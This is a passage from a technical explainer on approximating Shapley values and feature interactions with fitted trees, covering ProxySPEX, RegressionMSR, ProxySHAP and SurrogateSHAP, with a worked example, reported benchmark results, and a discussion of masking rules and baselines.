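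This two-split tree matches the network on every coalition, so it needs no correction. Its Shapley values come from adding up the contributions of its leaves. To reach a given leaf, a coalition must include r particular features and exclude l others. If the leaf predicts c, its contribution is

$$c\,\frac{(r-1)!\;l!}{(r+l)!} \quad \text{to each included feature,} \qquad -c\,\frac{r!\,(l-1)!}{(r+l)!} \quad \text{to each excluded one}$$

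The leaf for "x1 unmasked" predicts 1 and contributes 1 to x1. The leaf for "x1 masked, x2 unmasked" also predicts 1, and contributes 1/2 to x2 and −1/2 to x1. The last leaf predicts 0 and contributes nothing. The totals are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and they would be the same if the tree tested x2 first. (This calculation is interventional TreeSHAP with the fully masked input as the background.)

Masked runs are also the right inputs for measuring fidelity, because they directly show the errors over coalitions that limit the accuracy of a tree's Shapley values.

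How the masks are drawn still matters. Some methods first choose the number of features to leave unmasked, giving every number the same probability, because the Shapley value weights each coalition size equally. The masks are then correlated: when x3 is unmasked, x1 and x2 are more likely to be unmasked too. In the example, the average output is 5/6 with x3 unmasked and 1/2 with it masked, so a split on x3 reduces the variance by 0.028, compared with 0.111 for a split on x1. A very small tree in a larger problem could therefore give some credit to an unused feature like x3. But every combination of masks occurs, so further splits or the correction can remove that credit.

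### ProxySPEX and language models

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fitted boosted trees to masked runs of language models and of a model that matches images with captions. Each input had between 60 and 512 features, which were words, sentences or image patches. They masked a word by replacing it with a marker for missing text. Their largest setting used about 16,000 runs for a 256-word review.

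ProxySPEX doesn't compute Shapley values on the trees directly. It first rewrites the trees as a sum of terms, one for each set T of features:

$$g(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T)$$

This is a Fourier transform, and the coefficient F(T) measures the joint effect of the features in T. The algorithm keeps only the largest coefficients (about 200 were enough in two of the tests), and can then adjust them by regression on the original runs. The Shapley values follow from

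$$\phi_j = -2 \sum_{T \ni j,\; |T| \text{ odd}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

For the network in the running example, the coefficient is 3/4 for the empty set and −1/4 for each of {x1}, {x2} and {x1, x2}. The Shapley value of x1 is therefore −2 × (−1/4) = 1/2. The formula excludes the coefficient for {x1, x2} because that set has an even number of features, so discarding it would leave the Shapley values unchanged. Discarding the equally large coefficient for {x2} would reduce the Shapley value of x2 to 0.

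Butler and colleagues chose trees because interactions in language models tend to be hierarchical. If three words have a large joint effect, pairs of those words usually have large effects too. They measured this on 20 inputs from two tasks. For each set of features with one of the largest coefficients, they removed one feature at a time and checked whether the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest. On average, it was in more than 80% of cases.

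An algorithm that chooses one split at a time needs this hierarchical structure, as the XOR task in the last section showed. In simulations by Butler and colleagues, boosted trees also did worse on functions without it.

On real inputs, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs of new masked runs about as well as an earlier method, SPEX, while using roughly a tenth as many runs. Its predictions were also about 15% to 25% better on average than those of a linear model of the masks. Butler and colleagues then tested the explanations directly on the models by removing the features each explanation chose and running the models without them. Removing the features chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output more than removing those chosen by the linear model.

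However, ProxySPEX doesn't estimate the error that remains, so its scores describe the simplified trees. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that if the trees fit badly, the interactions ProxySPEX finds may not represent the model.

### Estimating the correction from sampled runs

RegressionMSR adds the missing correction. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, estimate each score from m sampled coalitions as

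$$\hat{\phi}_j = \phi_j(g) + \frac{1}{m} \sum_{S \text{ sampled}} \bigl[v(S) - g(S)\bigr]\,\frac{a_j(S)}{D(S)}$$

D(S) is the probability of drawing the coalition S, and a_j(S) is the weight of v(S) in the formula for j's Shapley value. The weight is positive if S contains j and negative if it doesn't. Every run therefore helps estimate every feature's score, whereas sampling random orders uses each run for only one or two features.

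Without a tree, the formula would multiply these weights by the full outputs instead of the residuals, which produces much more noise. In the running example, with every coalition size equally likely and 100 independent draws, the standard error for x2 is 0.20 without a tree and 0.06 with the single-split tree, even though that tree gives x2 no credit. Witter and colleagues prove more generally that, with a number of runs proportional to the number of features, the squared error of the scores stays below a chosen fraction of the tree's weighted squared residuals.

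Using the same runs to fit the tree and to correct it causes bias. Suppose the sample for the running example contains four coalitions: no features, x3 alone, x1 alone, and all three. The network outputs 0, 0, 1 and 1, respectively. A tree that splits on x1 fits all four perfectly, so the residuals and the estimated correction are zero, and the scores stay at (1, 0, 0). A new run with only x2 unmasked would reveal the error, since the network outputs 1 and the tree predicts 0.

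Witter and colleagues avoid this by cross-fitting. They divide the runs into ten parts, fit trees to nine, and use the remaining part for the correction. They repeat this until each part has been used once for the correction, then average the results. This makes the estimates unbiased, meaning they equal the network's Shapley values on average over repeated samples. Cross-fitting was more accurate than reusing all the runs in 90 of the 112 comparisons that used trees. Reusing the runs was 2.6 to 9.9 times faster, but its squared error was typically 1.8 times as large.

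They tested the method on eight tabular data sets, with 40 runs per feature. For the four data sets with fewer than 30 features, they explained a neural network and computed its true Shapley values by running it on every coalition. For the other four, they explained a random forest, whose exact values can be computed from its trees. The table gives the squared error as a fraction of the squared size of the true values, in units of 0.0001. The middle and right-hand columns average the published results for the individual data sets.

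| Method | All eight | Neural networks | Random forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation SHAP (random orders) | 14.8 | 25.9 | 3.68 |
| Kernel SHAP (linear regression on masks) | 8.76 | 11.1 | 6.39 |
| Leverage SHAP (the same, with better-chosen masks) | 4.57 | 6.33 | 2.81 |
| RegressionMSR with boosted trees | 1.35 | 1.67 | 1.03 |

On average, RegressionMSR's squared error was 11 times lower than Permutation SHAP's, 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. The typical error was about 3.8% of the size of the true values for Permutation SHAP and 1.2% for RegressionMSR.

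The fitted trees had a larger advantage over all three rivals for neural networks than for models made of trees, where one might expect them to do best. Two data sets, on incomes and bicycle rentals, account for most of the average error for the neural networks. On real-estate prices, Leverage SHAP was slightly more accurate than the trees, though all the methods were almost exact.

With very few runs per feature, the method can't fit useful trees and does worse than Kernel SHAP. It also explains one prediction at a time, so global scores require repeating the process for many predictions. For 1,000 predictions with 20 features, 40 runs per feature comes to 800,000 runs, about four times as many as the permutation test at the end of the last section.

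### When the correction adds more noise than it removes

A correction removes the tree's systematic error but adds random error. With the single-split tree in the running example, the uncorrected scores have a total squared error of 0.25, all of it from x2. A correction based on m independent draws replaces this with an expected error of about 1.58/m, spread over all three features. The correction therefore reduces the error on average if m is at least seven.

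A tree's Shapley values can be correct even when it predicts the network's output poorly. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two features is unmasked and 0 otherwise, and the tree predicts 1/2 for every coalition. The tree misses the whole pattern, but both features have a Shapley value of zero in the network and in the tree. An estimated correction can then only make the scores worse.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) examines this trade-off for interactions as well as single features. The interaction of two features is the change in output from unmasking both, minus the changes from unmasking each alone, averaged over the other features' masks. For x1 and x2 in the running example, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because each makes the other redundant. Two features can interact in a tree only if they appear on the same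 path, so the single-split tree gives 0 and the correction would have to supply the entire interaction.

ProxySHAP computes interactions exactly from the leaves of boosted trees, then adds a correction like RegressionMSR's where it is likely to help. Working from the leaves avoids computing the Fourier coefficients that ProxySPEX uses, of which there can be up to 4^D for a tree of depth D. In most of the ProxySHAP paper's timing tests, this made the calculation from 2 to more than 10,000 times faster.

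They prove that if coalition sizes are equally likely, the variance of the correction is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\log d}{m} \;\text{ for single features,} \qquad \frac{d^{\,k-1}}{m} \;\text{ for interactions of } k \ge 2 \text{ features}$$

where d is the number of features and m the number of sampled coalitions. The variance is also proportional to the square of the largest residual. For three-way interactions, going from 20 features to 60 multiplies the bound by nine.

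The noise grows because a few rare runs have very large weights. With 60 features, the run that leaves only x1 and x2 unmasked comes up about once in 108,000 draws, and the estimate of their interaction multiplies that run's residual by 1,830. For the score of x1 alone, the run that leaves only x1 unmasked comes up once in 3,660 draws and has a weight of 61.

Thies and colleagues therefore recommend using the correction mainly for models with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is much larger than d^(k−1). This advice applies mostly to interactions. In their experiments, the correction continued to help with the Shapley values of single features. It helped with pairs in models of up to 90 features if there were enough runs, but it increased the error for three-way interactions in models with more than 30 features.

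The 30-feature limit could be different for neural networks. The evidence for it comes from 32 tabular data sets, and the type of model explained changed with the number of features. It was always TabPFN, a neural network for tables, with 25 features or fewer, and always a set of boosted trees with 30 or more. Boosted trees may imitate other boosted trees especially well, which would leave less for the correction to fix.

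A separate test on a large neural network gives some support to the advice. Thies and colleagues explained how CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scored 200 image–caption pairs, each divided into about 60 to 72 words and patches. The correction made the calculation take about ten times as long without improving the explanations. They used up to 100,000 runs for pairwise interactions, far more than d^(k−1), so meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that a correction will help. However, the test used Banzhaf interactions, which weight all coalitions equally, whereas the condition was derived for Shapley interactions.

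Across 54 data sets, ProxySHAP usually had a lower error than ProxySPEX and the other methods, often by a factor of ten or more. The main exceptions were pairwise interactions in models with about 30 features, where a regression method called KernelSHAP-IQ sometimes did better if it had many runs. The model being explained was a neural network for 30 of the data sets, but for only one of the 25 with at least 30 features. The results for large neural networks therefore come almost entirely from that data set and the CLIP test.

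ProxySHAP fits and corrects its trees with the same runs. Thies and colleagues found that using separate runs for the two steps made the interaction estimates less accurate. This may not contradict the cross-fitting results of Witter and colleagues, because separate sets leave fewer runs for each step, while tenfold cross-fitting fits each set of trees to 90% of the runs and still uses every run in a correction.

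*SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) omits the correction and uses the other steps to measure how much each contributor of training data, such as an artist or a hospital, affects an image generator. It leaves out contributors instead of masking features. In a simulated test with ten contributors, its boosted trees had an error of 0.010 after 512 runs, compared with 0.085 for Kernel SHAP. But ten contributors form only 1,024 coalitions, so the trees could learn from up to half of them. With hundreds of contributors, the sample covers a tiny fraction of the coalitions, and the trees' errors on the rest remain uncorrected in the scores.

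### The masking rule and the baseline

Even an exact correction only recovers the Shapley values of v, and the masking rule determines v. The residuals measure the trees' error against network outputs produced under the same rule, so no number of runs can show that the rule was a poor choice.

Masked runs show that a feature is unused only if masking changes each feature independently of the others. With the conditional rule from the first section, trees fitted to the masked runs would accurately reproduce x3's misleading score of 1/12 at (1, 1, 2), with or without a correction. The baseline matters just as much, since using the row (1, 0, 1) instead of zeros would again reduce all three scores to 0.

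Witter and colleagues replaced masked features with the values from one baseline row, so each coalition took one run. For their larger tabular data sets, Thies and colleagues averaged over 50 background rows, which takes 50 runs per coalition but makes the scores depend less on any one row.

For text, Butler and colleagues used the same missing-text marker with several language models, including DistilBERT and Llama models. DistilBERT's original training included such a marker, but the Llama models were trained to predict the next word. Part of a word's score in a Llama model could therefore come from the marker rather than the loss of the word. To check, a researcher could delete the words or replace them with neutral ones and see whether the same words still score highest.
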